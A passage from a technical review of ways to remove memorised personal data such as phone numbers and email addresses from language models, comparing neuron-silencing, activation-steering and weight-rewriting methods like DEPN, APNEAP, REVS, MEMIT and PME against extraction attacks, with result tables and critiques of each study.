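On the Enron data, the masks reduced memorisation more than gradient ascent did, with a similar loss of accuracy on other text. On the court data with the smaller model, they also reduced memorisation more, to 18.1% accuracy against 25.1% for gradient ascent, but accuracy on other text fell further, to 50.2% against 54.9%.

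These figures make it difficult to tell how much of the memorised text is gone. The larger model's top prediction is still correct for 17.7% of the private Enron tokens. Some of these may be guessable, but the study has no model trained without the emails to show how many. Both measures also count only the top prediction. In one example, the treated model answered with a name copied from the prompt, and the correct name may have been its second choice. The team also did not switch off random neurons for comparison, although doing so had accounted for half of DEPN's effect.

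Private and general knowledge share some neurons. In the court data, Chen and colleagues had to switch off about 3.5% of neurons to bring memorisation accuracy on private tokens close to zero, but accuracy on other text began to fall at 2%. They also found that masks learned from two samples of dates overlapped much more than masks for dates and names. A developer would therefore need to search separately for each type of information.

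### The privacy seesaw

A developer rarely knows everything a model has memorised and can remove only the leaks that someone has found. In *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024), a team that included three of DEPN's developers, examined what happens to the undiscovered leaks when the known ones are removed. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 137-million-parameter model, on the Enron emails, in which they counted 27,450 phone numbers. They treated a number as memorised if its exposure was above 15, and 93 met that threshold. They used the 22 with an exposure above 20 to represent the leaks that a developer would be likely to discover.

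The team then used DEPN to remove these 22 numbers and measured the exposure of all the others.

| Phone numbers | Count | Average exposure before | Average exposure after | Fell | Rose | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 22 | 22.36 | 12.47 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| All memorised, including the targeted | 93 | 16.13 | 11.85 | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| Not memorised | 27,357 | 8.62 | 8.28 | 22,901 | 977 | 3,479 |

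The average fell in every group, but 977 people whose numbers had not been at much risk were now slightly or considerably more exposed. Wu and colleagues call this the privacy seesaw. (Their text gives three increases among the memorised numbers, where the table has six.)

These counts show that the side effect exists, but not how harmful it is. A rise of 0.01 counts the same as a rise of 10, and the study does not report how many numbers crossed the threshold for memorisation. Any change to a model will also raise some of 27,000 values by chance. Editing random neurons for comparison would show how many of the 977 increases come from editing privacy neurons in particular.

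The team found that the seesaw was worse when they targeted few numbers or edited few neurons. When they targeted all 93 memorised numbers, none of those became more exposed, and the count of increases among the others fell to 842. With just over ten neurons switched off, exposure rose for 36 of the 93 and fell for only 25. With more than 2,500 switched off, it rose for none of them, but perplexity almost doubled, from 8.83 to 16.74.

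### Activation patching instead of zeroing

The proposed remedy, APNEAP, addresses both conditions. To enlarge the set of targets, the developer sends each known private text to GPT-4 and asks it to write imitations. If the texts contain real personal data, this creates a new problem by disclosing them to another company.

To edit more neurons without ruining the model, APNEAP shifts their activations instead of setting them to zero. The developer pairs each private text with a harmless version, for example one with the phone number replaced by zeros, and records the activations of the selected neurons for both. The steering vector V is the average difference:

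V = average of (activations for private text − activations for harmless text)

While the model runs, APNEAP replaces the activations H with H + 10V. As printed, this formula moves them towards the private text and beyond it, although one would expect the opposite direction. The sign may be a misprint, or the method may work by pushing the neurons far outside their normal range.

A small test favours the second explanation, because the direction of the steering vector apparently mattered little. *SEA privacy* (djdumpling, 2025) describes a class project at Yale in which three students compared steering vectors with random noise on GPT-Neo 1.3B and the Enron emails. The mean reciprocal rank of private tokens fell by 43.2% with APNEAP's vector and by 42.9% with noise. Exposure fell by 30.6% with the vector and by 43.6% with noise.

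Wu and colleagues compared the results with those of a model retrained on the same data without the private texts. For email addresses and medical records, whose personal details the team had invented, the table gives the mean reciprocal rank as a percentage.

| Private data | Before | DEPN | APNEAP | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers (exposure) | 16.13 | 11.85 | 9.23 | 3.44 |
| Email addresses (rank score) | 88.5 | 84.8 | 71.6 | 39.5 |
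| Medical records (rank score) | 82.8 | 75.9 | 64.4 | 51.7 |

APNEAP closed about half the gap to the retrained model for phone numbers and a third for email addresses. It matched or beat retraining only on perplexity (8.92 against 9.03 in the phone test), although Wu and colleagues describe it as comparable to retraining or even better. Exposure did not rise for any of the 93 memorised numbers. Most of the improvement came from the steering vector, since adding GPT-4's imitations to plain DEPN lowered average exposure only from 11.85 to 11.72.

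Steering more neurons lowered exposure further, to 4.50 with about 1,200 neurons and 1.39 with about 3,500, at a perplexity near 10. An exposure of 1.39 is below that of the retrained model, so an attacker could search from the bottom of the list, as with Proactive Privacy Amnesia.

The team also tested one phone number with several prompts. Before editing, its exposure was 33.22, the maximum for ten-digit numbers, which means the model ranked it first among ten billion candidates. After editing, its exposure was 13.28 with the original prompt, a rank of about one million, and between 10.11 and 13.76 with other wordings. This is better than DEPN's result with reworded prompts, but it is based on a single phone number.

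APNEAP reduced leakage much less in an independent test. In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models from the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen families on the European court judgments and sampled 10,000 texts from each without a prompt. They counted names, places and mentions of ethnic or national origin that also appeared in the training data. APNEAP reduced precision (the share of generated items that appeared in the training data) by about 10–18%, but reduced recall (the share of all such items in the training data that the models generated) by only about 1–3%.

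Hughes and colleagues also offer an explanation for the seesaw. They traced which attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, help produce each type of personal information, and which connections between heads carry it. Depending on the model, two types shared 54–96% of their important heads but only 23–50% of their important connections. Disabling a shared component to protect one type could therefore disturb another. Cutting the connections shared by all types reduced recall in the medium-sized GPT-2 from 8.5% to 1.2%, while perplexity rose from about 9 to 10. They studied attention heads, so their results can only suggest what happens when a developer edits feed-forward neurons.

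APNEAP applies its shift while the model runs rather than storing it in the weights, so users of an open-weight model can leave it out. The developer would have to make the shift permanent, for instance by adding a constant to the feed-forward block's output.

### Neurons shared across languages

A model that learned a phone number from an English email can often reveal it when asked in Chinese. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, tested whether neuron editing prevents this. They fine-tuned three models on the English versions of 4,434 synthetic texts containing people's jobs, phone numbers and email addresses, then asked questions in six languages. DEPN, with neurons chosen from the English texts, reduced the mean reciprocal rank of the private tokens by 23.2% in English but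 by only 10.0–13.8% in the other languages.

The team then ran the same integrated-gradient search separately in each of the six languages. They classed a neuron as universal if the search selected it in all six, and as language-specific otherwise. Most of the neurons selected in each language were universal. Llama 3.1 8B had 1,754 universal privacy neurons and between 327 and 412 language-specific ones per language. Their method, MPNC, switches off both groups.

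| Model | Rank score before | DEPN | APNEAP | MPNC | Perplexity before | Perplexity after MPNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 22.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 16.2 | 17.8 |

The scores are averages over the six languages. MPNC was the most effective of the three methods, but the private tokens remain easy to find. A model that ranked every correct token second would score 0.50, so an attacker who tries a few alternatives for each token would still recover many strings.

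Comparisons with random neurons gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off 500 targeted neurons lowered the score for French prompts from 0.530 to 0.401, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 0.521. But with 2,000 neurons switched off in Qwen2.5 7B, Japanese prompts scored 0.583 after targeted editing and 0.562 after random editing, so random editing worked better. The search evidently finds neurons that matter in many cases, but it isn't reliable across all models and languages.

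### A reference model without personal data

DEPN and its successors give high scores to neurons that make a private string more likely, but a neuron that helps the model write any name, or any English sentence, may also score highly. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, try to separate the two kinds of neuron with JEPA-PRUNE, which compares the leaking model with one trained on the same records without the personal data.

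Both models use the same frozen base model and differ only in a small set of added weights. The developer fine-tunes the private model on the original records. For the reference model, the developer first replaces each piece of personal data with an invented one of similar shape, so that "Parker" might become "Tavomi" and every digit a random digit. The reference model learns to predict this altered text, and a second loss trains it to predict its summary of a record with the personal data masked out from its summary of the same record with invented data. This second task is the "joint-embedding predictive architecture" (JEPA) in the method's name, and it encourages the model to represent what a record is about rather than whom it concerns.

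The developer then collects up to 100 records that the private model leaks, meaning that it ranks the true name first among 50 candidates and the base model does not. For each record x, let x° be the version with labels such as [FIRSTNAME] in place of the personal data. The method measures how far the private model's final hidden vector for a text z lies from the reference model's vector for x°:

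J(z) = 1 − cos(h_private(z), h_reference(x°))

J is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1. Integrated gradients divide this distance among the neurons, again in 20 steps. Here the method scales all neurons in a block together, so it can score them in one pass through the steps. The contributions in a block add up to approximately the change in J from switching off the whole block, a property called completeness, but they do not exactly predict the effect of switching off a single neuron.

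The method computes each neuron's contribution twice, as C(x) for the original record and C(x°) for the labelled one, and combines them into a specificity score:

S = (C(x) − C(x°)) / (|C(x)| + |C(x°)| + ε)

where ε is a small stabilising term. Suppose that one neuron contributes 10 to the distance with the real name and 9 without it, while another contributes 0.5 and 0.05. The first has the larger difference, but it is active either way. Leaving out ε, its specificity is 1/19, or about 0.05, while that of the second is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. JEPA-PRUNE keeps neurons for which both C(x) and S are positive, lets the records vote and switches off the winners. It counts attention units as neurons too.

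Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on 5,000 synthetic records or 5,000 court judgments, after JEPA-PRUNE switched off 1.6% of its neurons. To extract names, the attacker sampled 10,240 texts without a prompt. To infer a masked name, the attacker chose among 50 candidates, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The last two columns give perplexity on unseen text as a multiple of its value before pruning.

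| Treatment | Names extracted, synthetic | Names extracted, court | Names inferred, synthetic | Names inferred, court | Perplexity, synthetic | Perplexity, court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 474 | 126 | 40.9% | 48.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Random neurons | 489 | 80 | 21.6% | 40.2% | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| DEPN | 91 | 8 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 258 | 128 |
| JEPA-PRUNE | 59 | 9 | 8.6% | 26.3% | 0.86 | 1.16 |

The comparison with random neurons is much clearer here than in the earlier studies. JEPA-PRUNE reduced the number of synthetic names extracted by 88%, whereas switching off as many random neurons in the same layers did not reduce it. On the court records, however, the result depended heavily on the attack. The number of extracted names fell from 126 to 9, but an attacker with a list of candidates still picked the right name in a quarter of cases. The method also protected only names, because it had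 looked only for leaked names. In Llama 3.2 1B, the attacker's success with masked organisations fell only from 33.9% to 33.6%.

Switching off neurons badly degraded small Llama models. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, switching off 0.8% of the neurons in Llama 3.2 1B multiplied its perplexity by 55. On the synthetic records, randomly pruning 3.2% of the same model's neurons reduced inference accuracy to 3.7% and raised perplexity by about half. Pruning the same share with JEPA-PRUNE reduced accuracy to 3.0% but multiplied perplexity by more than five.

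In this study's rerun, DEPN multiplied perplexity by at least 26 in every model and dataset, even though it switched off fewer neurons than JEPA-PRUNE. In Llama 3.2 3B, switching off about 0.01% of the neurons made perplexity on court judgments 114 times higher. Shaaban and Elmahallawy attribute such damage to DEPN's lack of a reference model, without which it cannot distinguish neurons for private data from those for ordinary text.

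That may be part of the explanation, but the adaptation probably matters too. DEPN was designed for BERT, and the two researchers had to change how it computes scores and chooses records to run it on models that generate text from left to right. Dong and colleagues also ran DEPN on Llama 3.1 8B, and English perplexity rose only from 20.8 to 23.9. In the rerun, the same model's perplexity increased more than a thousandfold. The method seems to be very sensitive to details of the selection, which is a weakness, but the 26-fold increase is not inherent to DEPN.

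A developer who can build the reference model could publish it instead of the pruned one. For Gemma 2 2B and the synthetic records, the attacker extracted no training names from the reference model. Its perplexity on unseen text was 2.2 times that of the private model, but 7% lower on the tokens outside personal data. JEPA-PRUNE reduced perplexity on those tokens by 25%, but still leaked 59 names. For an open-weight release, a model that never saw the names is safer, provided that the developer's software found all of them in the training text.

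Shaaban and Elmahallawy designed JEPA-PRUNE for a model behind a query interface. They exclude white-box attacks, so their attacker can send prompts and see token probabilities but cannot access the weights. They warn that pruned content may resurface after further fine-tuning or quantization, both of which are routine for people who download open-weight models.

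## Rewriting weights so that private tokens are no longer favoured

Switching a neuron off removes everything it contributes. The neuron's column of output weights gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, so a neuron that makes "keller" more likely in Maria's address may also help the model write many other words. A more selective edit keeps the neuron active but rewrites its column so that the private token scores lower and the other tokens score roughly as before.

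Rewriting can also suppress a token that silencing leaves in place, because silencing a neuron can only reduce its contribution to zero, while rewriting its column can make its contribution to that token negative. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, using the first words of *Pride and Prejudice*. Silencing one neuron that contributed to the memorised continuation did not change the model's output, but rewriting its column did.

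Ashuach and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit on email addresses that GPT-J had memorised. They measured efficacy, a score for how far the private tokens dropped in the model's ranking, and specificity, the percentage of other memorised addresses that the model still reproduced. Zeroing five neurons, as DEPN would, gave an efficacy of 73.8 but a specificity of 0. Zeroing one neuron gave an efficacy of 6.8 and a specificity of 31.9. Their method, REVS (rank editing in the vocabulary space), gave an efficacy of 96.1 and a specificity of 61.8.

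### How REVS edits a neuron

REVS handles one token at a time. Suppose the model has written "send the draft to Maria Keller at m" and is about to add "keller". REVS applies the logit lens to the output of each feed-forward block to find the rank of "keller". It edits only the layers where the token ranks high, which for Llama 3 8B means roughly the top 750 of 128,256 tokens.

Within such a layer, REVS first takes the neurons with the highest activations in this context, 1,000 of them in Llama 3 8B. From these it picks the neurons whose columns rank "keller" highest, and it edits them one by one until the token has dropped far enough in the layer's output or the number of edited neurons reaches a limit, which was 45 per layer for email addresses. On GPT-J, combining the two criteria gave an overall score of 75.2, compared with 68.8 for activation alone and 22.4 for token association alone.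 A gradient-based choice, similar to DEPN's, scored 71.1, so most of the advantage over DEPN seems to come from the edit rather than from how the neurons are chosen.

To edit neuron j, REVS projects its column nⱼ to the vocabulary, overwrites the score of the private token t with a low value l, and projects the result back:

v = Unⱼ, then v_t = l, then nⱼ* = U⁺v

The matrix U⁺ is the pseudoinverse of U. U has no exact inverse, because a column in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers and would have to match 128,256 scores. The pseudoinverse gives the column whose scores are closest to the requested ones, measured by the sum of squared differences.

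A toy model with three tokens and two-number columns illustrates this. The rows of U are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the column (2, 1) gives the tokens scores of 2, 1 and 3. If the developer asks for scores of 2, 1 and 0, the column that comes closest is (1, 0), which gives 1, 0 and 1. The third score falls by 2 instead of 3, and the other two each fall by 1.

Hakimi and colleagues give a formula for the fraction of the requested change that one such step achieves. With u_t for the token's row in U, it is

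c_t = u_tᵀ(UᵀU)⁻¹u_t

In the toy model, c_t is 2/3 for the third token. The c_t values for a whole vocabulary add up to the number of entries in a column, so the average for Llama 3 8B is 4,096/128,256, or about 3%. REVS therefore repeats the step, starting with l = −10. Each time, it checks the token's new rank in the column and multiplies l by 1.3 if the token still ranks too high or by 0.8 if it has fallen too far. It stops when the token is near 105,000th place.

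### Why only two tokens

A model must produce every token of an address to recite it exactly, so suppressing one or two tokens is enough to prevent this. REVS edits the two rarest tokens of each string and leaves common parts such as the domain alone. Ashuach and colleagues estimate rarity from a token's number in the vocabulary, since higher numbers usually belong to rarer tokens. In their invented example, the model splits lewis.david@email.com into "le", "wis", ".d", "avid", "@email" and ".com", and REVS would edit "wis" and "avid".

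Rare tokens appear in little other text, so demoting them should do less harm. In tests on GPT-J, editing the two rarest tokens gave an efficacy of 96.1 and a specificity of 61.8, compared with 67.7 and 47.2 for the two most frequent. Editing two random tokens worked almost as well as editing the rarest, with 89.0 and 60.4.

Rarity is a questionable guide to what is secret, though. Anyone who knows that the address belongs to David Lewis can fill in "wis" and "avid" without the model. In mkeller74@example.com, only the "74" is impossible to guess, but a rule based on rarity might edit the surname and leave the digits.

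Rare tokens can also be harder to edit. Hakimi and colleagues tested a method that makes a single least-squares step per neuron and changes at most five columns. When they targeted the rarest token of each memorised passage, 80.8% of passages remained recoverable. This fell to 63.7% when they targeted the first suitable token, and to 50.0% when they targeted the token they predicted would be suppressed most. REVS probably avoids much of this problem by repeating its step until the token reaches the desired rank.

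### Results on Llama 3 8B

Ashuach and colleagues tested REVS on 205 email addresses and 203 long web addresses (URLs) that Llama 3 8B had memorised in pre-training. They removed 50 at a time and averaged the results over six random splits. To test REVS on numbers, they fine-tuned the model on sentences containing invented social security numbers, because it had memorised none of the 357 phone numbers in the same source text. Each social security number appeared in five sentences, and they gave REVS only one of them.

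The efficacy score divides a token's rank by 100, caps the result at 1, and takes the higher of the two results for each string. The table gives it as a percentage, so a score of 100 means that at least one edited token in every string was no longer among the model's top 100 choices.

| Method | Social security numbers: efficacy | Specificity | Emails: efficacy | Specificity | URLs: efficacy | Specificity |
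|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVS | 98.9 | 82.2 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 78.2 | 30.9 |
| Constrained gradient ascent | 63.9 | 24.3 | 53.0 | 49.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 |
| MEMIT, modified | 30.7 | 22.7 | 63.6 | 24.8 | 34.4 | 12.0 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 38.8 | 6.3 | 24.3 | 51.0 | 11.0 | 50.9 |
| RMU | 13.5 | 38.7 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 12.2 | 41.8 |

REVS worked very well on the invented numbers, including in the four sentences not used for the edits, where efficacy was 89.7. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 47.8% to 44.2%, perhaps because the edits had demoted tokens made of digits. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

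The results on real data are much weaker. For email addresses, the average efficacy of 59.7 could mean that a typical edited token ranks around 60th, or that some tokens rank far lower and others are still near the top. The model also lost a third of the addresses that REVS was supposed to leave alone. For URLs, efficacy was higher, but the model lost more than two thirds of the URLs it was supposed to keep.

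The edit also makes the model lose addresses that were not its targets. This hardly harms privacy, and a developer might even welcome it, but it would matter for public contact details. In a few examples that Ashuach and colleagues print, the edited model still gave the correct public addresses for Microsoft's customer support and the White House. It replaced the private addresses with either a placeholder or a plausible alternative, such as the same surname at a different institution.

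The baselines may look worse here than they are. The team tuned every method on the social security numbers and emails, but also rewrote NPO and RMU to act on single tokens instead of whole texts, which neither was designed to do. On GPT-J, the strongest competitor was Head-Projection, an edit that tries to keep the private token out of the top 100. It scored 78.8 overall on emails, close to REVS at 80.7.

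### The team's own tests on hidden layers

Ashuach and colleagues tested whether the private tokens still ranked high partway through the network by repeating the efficacy measurement with three attacks and keeping the worst result from any layer. The first attack uses the logit lens to read the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked tokens at each layer. It includes the lowest-ranked tokens to catch edits that push a token suspiciously far down. The second attack finds the tokens whose scores change most between neighbouring layers, and the third inserts random characters into the prompt before using the logit lens.

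On Llama 3 8B, the logit-lens scores for REVS were 59.7 for emails and 78.2 for URLs, the same as its efficacy scores, so the hidden layers revealed no more than the output. On GPT-J, efficacy for emails was 97.2 but the logit-lens score was only 81.1, so some tokens that were outside the top 100 in the final output were still visible in earlier layers.

The attack that uses changes between layers is a weak test of the defence, because it hardly worked even on the unedited model. Llama 3 8B's resistance score for emails was 91.2 before any edit and 91.9 after REVS. The attack that uses random characters was a better test, and resistance to it rose from 36.6 to 71.5. On the combined resistance score for emails, REVS (72.0) scored slightly lower than another edit, Max-Entropy (72.8), but Max-Entropy preserved only a fifth of the other addresses. Ashuach and colleagues list finer probes of the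 hidden layers as future work.

### REVS on another model

Hakimi and colleagues ran REVS on OLMo 7B with settings based on the published ones. They targeted 634 passages from books and web pages, each 20 tokens long, so the results concern memorised text in general, not personal data. After the edit, the model still reproduced 12.6% of the passages exactly or almost exactly under greedy decoding. When the team also tried beam search and sampling, for 21 outputs in all, they recovered 32.0%.

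REVS made an average of 376 column changes per passage. The team's own method, output vector editing, chooses the tokens where a change should suppress the most relative to its size. It left 24.5% of passages recoverable with five changes and 2.1% with twenty. But it did more damage than REVS to other text containing the same tokens. Where the original model had correctly predicted one of these tokens, the edited model failed 19.3% of the time with five changes and 53.3% with twenty, compared with 4.1% for REVS.

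Those figures come from restoring the model after every passage, but a developer would have to keep all the edits. After 100 passages, REVS had raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16.6 to about 18.7 and left 26.0% of the passages recoverable. Output vector editing with five changes per passage left only 3.7% recoverable, but it raised perplexity by 53 on average, and by anywhere from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the passages. On the three other models in the study, REVS left fewer passages recoverable than output vector editing, so neither method is clearly better.

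### MEMIT and the least-squares update

REVS changes columns one by one, whereas MEMIT, a method designed to correct facts, uses a single formula to calculate a change to the whole output matrix W of a feed-forward block. MEMIT treats W as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the list of activations that a context produces, and the value is the block's output, Wk.

Let the columns of K₀ be keys from ordinary text, K* the keys from the contexts to be edited, and V* the new values for those contexts. MEMIT looks for a change Δ that keeps the old outputs in place while producing the new ones, by minimising

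‖(W + Δ)K₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K* − V*‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ) = (V* − WK*)K*ᵀ

and therefore

Δ = (V* − WK*)K*ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹

The first factor is the difference between the new outputs and the current ones. The inverse reduces the change in directions that ordinary text uses a lot. Nobody can compute K₀ for an entire training set, but the formula needs only the product C = K₀K₀ᵀ, which the developer estimates by running sample text, often from Wikipedia, through the model.

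With a single private context k and a desired change r in its output, the formula simplifies to

Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (1 + s), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k

The output for the private context then changes by r · s/(1 + s). The edit achieves 90% of the change the developer asked for if s is 9, and half if s is 1. The number s is large when the context activates a combination of neurons that is rare in ordinary text. An email signature with an unusual layout should therefore be easier to edit than a phone number in a plain sentence.

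MEMIT uses gradient descent to find new value vectors that make the desired answer likely, and spreads the change over a few layers chosen in advance. It is also designed for facts with a subject, such as "Michael Jordan" in a statement about his sport. Private text often has no clear subject, as in "send me an email with your decision". Ashuach and colleagues used the end of the prompt instead, and changed the formula to lower the private token's probability without specifying a replacement. Ruzzetti and colleagues used the nearest person's name as the subject and a dummy string as the new answer. This difference helps explain why MEMIT did poorly in Ashuach and colleagues' tests but well in those by Ruzzetti and colleagues.

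### AlphaEdit's null-space projection

In MEMIT, each edit is a compromise between old outputs and new ones, and many small disturbances can add up. AlphaEdit multiplies the change by a projection matrix P that removes every direction in which the sampled ordinary text has keys:

W_new = W + ΔP, with PK₀ ≈ 0

So W_new K₀ ≈ WK₀, and the block's output for that text stays almost the same whatever Δ is. The remaining directions form the null space of K₀K₀ᵀ. The developer finds them by computing this matrix's eigenvectors and keeping those with eigenvalues close to zero.

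Suppose keys have two entries and ordinary text uses only the first. The projection then restricts edits to the second entry. If a private context has the key (3, 4), the developer can still get any output by changing the weights attached to the 4, but if the key is (3, 0), the projection leaves nothing to act on and the edit has no effect. Real keys lie between these extremes. The projection protects only text that resembles the sample, and only approximately, because few directions are completely unused.

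### Private Memorization Editing

Private Memorization Editing (PME), the method of Ruzzetti and colleagues, applies the least-squares formula to whole memorised contexts. The developer first prompts the model with 200-token passages from its training data and collects those that the model completes with a real email address or phone number. For each passage collected, PME chooses a dummy value, such as "mail@domain.com" or "phone_number". It then uses gradient descent to adjust the last layer's hidden vector xᴸ, producing a vector x* that makes the dummy the likely continuation.

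PME then divides x* among the layers according to how much each had helped to build the original vector. If xˡ is the sum of the feed-forward outputs up to layer l, the layer's share is

wˡ = (xˡ · xᴸ) / ‖xᴸ‖², rescaled so that the shares add up to 1

and its new value is wˡx*. The key is the list of activations at the end of the memorised passage. With keys and values in hand, PME computes Δ for every layer except the last. This needs one extra pass through the model per passage and avoids MEMIT's separate search for the right layers. The division is only a rough model of the network, since it leaves out the attention blocks.

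The table shows how many strings an attacker extracted with the 200-token passages before and after each edit.

| Model | Type of string | Before | After PME | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Email | 179 | 0 | 1 |
| | Phone | 34 | 1 | 2 |
| | URL | 75 | 16 | 11 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Email | 286 | 1 | 1 |
| | Phone | 74 | 2 | 3 |
| | URL | 106 | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-J | Email | 537 | 0 | 0 |
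| | Phone | 161 | 5 | 1 |
| | URL | 168 | 2 | 16 |

PME almost eliminated extraction of emails and phone numbers, as did MEMIT. The edit also worked on prompts it was not computed from. With only 50 tokens of context, email leaks from GPT-J fell from 353 to 1, and with the best name-based prompt they fell from 68 to 0. GRACE, which adds a lookup module to one layer without changing the weights, was much less effective on prompts it had not stored. It reduced email leaks from 537 to 7 with the 200-token passages it had stored, but only from 476 to 386 with 100 tokens.

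Ruzzetti and colleagues then edited all the leaked emails, phone numbers and URLs in GPT-J together. Of 866 strings that leaked with 200-token contexts, 2 still leaked after PME and 4 after MEMIT. PME changed the model's other output less. Its continuations of book passages had an average similarity of 0.90 to the original model's, against 0.81 for MEMIT, and perplexity on Wikipedia text was practically unchanged. The team also checked for a privacy seesaw. PME newly exposed no correct strings in their test set, while MEMIT exposed between one and four, depending on prompt length.

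These counts measure only whether the model's first choice has changed. PME makes the dummy address likely but has no term that lowers the probability of the real one, which could still be the second choice. The results after editing come from greedy decoding with one output per prompt. REVS also looked much better in that setting than it did with 21 outputs. Ashuach and colleagues used a stricter rank-based score, on which their version of MEMIT reached 88.2 for emails on GPT-J, but the edited model could reproduce only 58.1% of the other addresses. Ruzzetti and colleagues did not run a comparable test on neighbouring addresses.

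Like a refusal, the dummy email address reveals whose data the developer edited. Anyone with a copy of the Pile can prompt the published model with passages from the dataset and see which ones produce "mail@domain.com".

### PME in Italian, and prompts in other languages

In *Protecting the Privacy in Velvet with Model Editing*, Xompero, Ruzzetti and colleagues applied PME to Velvet-2B, a model for Italian and English. Its developers had tried to remove personal information from the training data, but the team still found several hundred passages in the Italian part of that data that made the model output an email address.

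| Length of context | Passages | Leaks before | Leaks after PME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 83 | 75 | 7–9 |
| 100 tokens | 380 | 341 | 12–16 |
| 200 tokens | 34 | 31 | 16–17 |

The ranges cover three versions of the edit, which estimated C from Italian text, English text or both. About half the leaks survived with the longest contexts. The team suggests that the small number of passages explains this, but it isn't obvious why having fewer strings to edit should make each edit weaker. With 34 passages, chance may play a part. Whatever the reason, the near-perfect figures for GPT-J can't be assumed to carry over to other models.

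The choice of sample text had little effect on leakage, but it affected what else the model lost. Editing the 380 passages with C estimated from English alone reduced accuracy on an Italian word-prediction test from 45.2% to 42.1%. With Italian or mixed text, accuracy stayed at 45.2%. This is expected because the formula protects only the kind of text used to estimate C.

Nazare and colleagues, a group that includes several of PME's developers, have since shown that attackers can change the language too. When they translated English training passages into Italian, Spanish, French and German, models still completed some of them with the memorised personal data. The share of English leaks that also occurred in translation was larger in more multilingual models. In the middle layers, a faithful translation produced a hidden vector closer to the original's than an English paraphrase did. An edit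 tied to the English vector might therefore partly prevent leaks from translated passages, but Nazare and colleagues did not test any edited models. They note that developers of such defences have mostly evaluated them in one language.

### Fact editing as a baseline for unlearning

If an edit can replace one answer with another, it can also replace an answer with "I don't know". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods this way against four standard unlearning methods in *Editing as Unlearning*. They used general facts the models had learned in pre-training and synthetic contracts the models had learned in fine-tuning. Neither set contains real private data. The table shows how much Llama 2 7B's answers overlap with the correct ones. The overlap should be low for the forgotten questions and high for the retained ones. Before unlearning, it was 0.82 for the facts and 1.0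 for the contracts.

| Method | 40 facts: forgotten | Retained | 20 contract questions: forgotten | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

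AlphaEdit was the best method for the pre-trained facts. Rewording the questions raised its overlap only from 0.08 to 0.14, compared with a rise from 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference. The older methods did better on the contracts, where AlphaEdit destroyed most of the answers it was meant to retain and WISE forgot little. Li and colleagues suggest that models store pre-trained and fine-tuned knowledge differently and that editing suits the former. This would favour editing for personal information from pre-training data, but results on famous books and their writers are weak evidence of how well editing would remove a string that appeared in a few emails.

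On Mistral 7B, WISE had an overlap of only 0.13 on retained facts, and AlphaEdit had 0.12 on retained contract answers. These figures don't support the study's claim that both methods perform well in all settings.

MEMIT and its predecessor ROME, which makes one edit at a time, failed completely at these numbers of deletions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the weights moving too far as edits accumulate. Because one refusal can answer many questions, they joined five questions into each prompt and paired it with a single refusal, which turned 80 deletions into 16 edits. On a scale from 1 (useless) to 2 (ideal), MEMIT then scored 1.63, about the same as AlphaEdit. Joining more than five questions made the results worse because the prompts became too long to edit reliably. Private emails are already long, so a developer would have less room to combine them. AlphaEdit and WISE remained effective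 without merging as the number of deletions rose from 20 to 100, which is far fewer than the hundreds of strings that PME handled at once.

Hossain (2025) reached a similar conclusion in an MIT master's thesis, *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, after testing ROME, WISE and a third editing method on TOFU's invented authors. Editing beat current unlearning methods in some settings, but it too could not cover everything the model was meant to forget without harming overall performance.

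For an open-weight release, it also matters where a method stores its edits. WISE puts them in a side memory, which users could bypass just as they could switch off BLADE's added weights. AlphaEdit, MEMIT, PME and REVS overwrite the original weights. However, twenty volunteers rated WISE's refusals as the most trustworthy, while AlphaEdit at first answered "204 years ago" when asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*.

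## Whether the altered weights are the ones that store the information

Neuron editing relies on the assumption that a model stores a private string in particular neurons and that a localisation method can find them. An edit can stop a leak even if this assumption is false, because damage to almost any part of the model can stop it from reproducing the string. That may be enough for a hosted model. But if an open-weight model is edited in the wrong place, the weights that store the string remain in the published file, where users can try to reactivate them.

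### Conflicting maps

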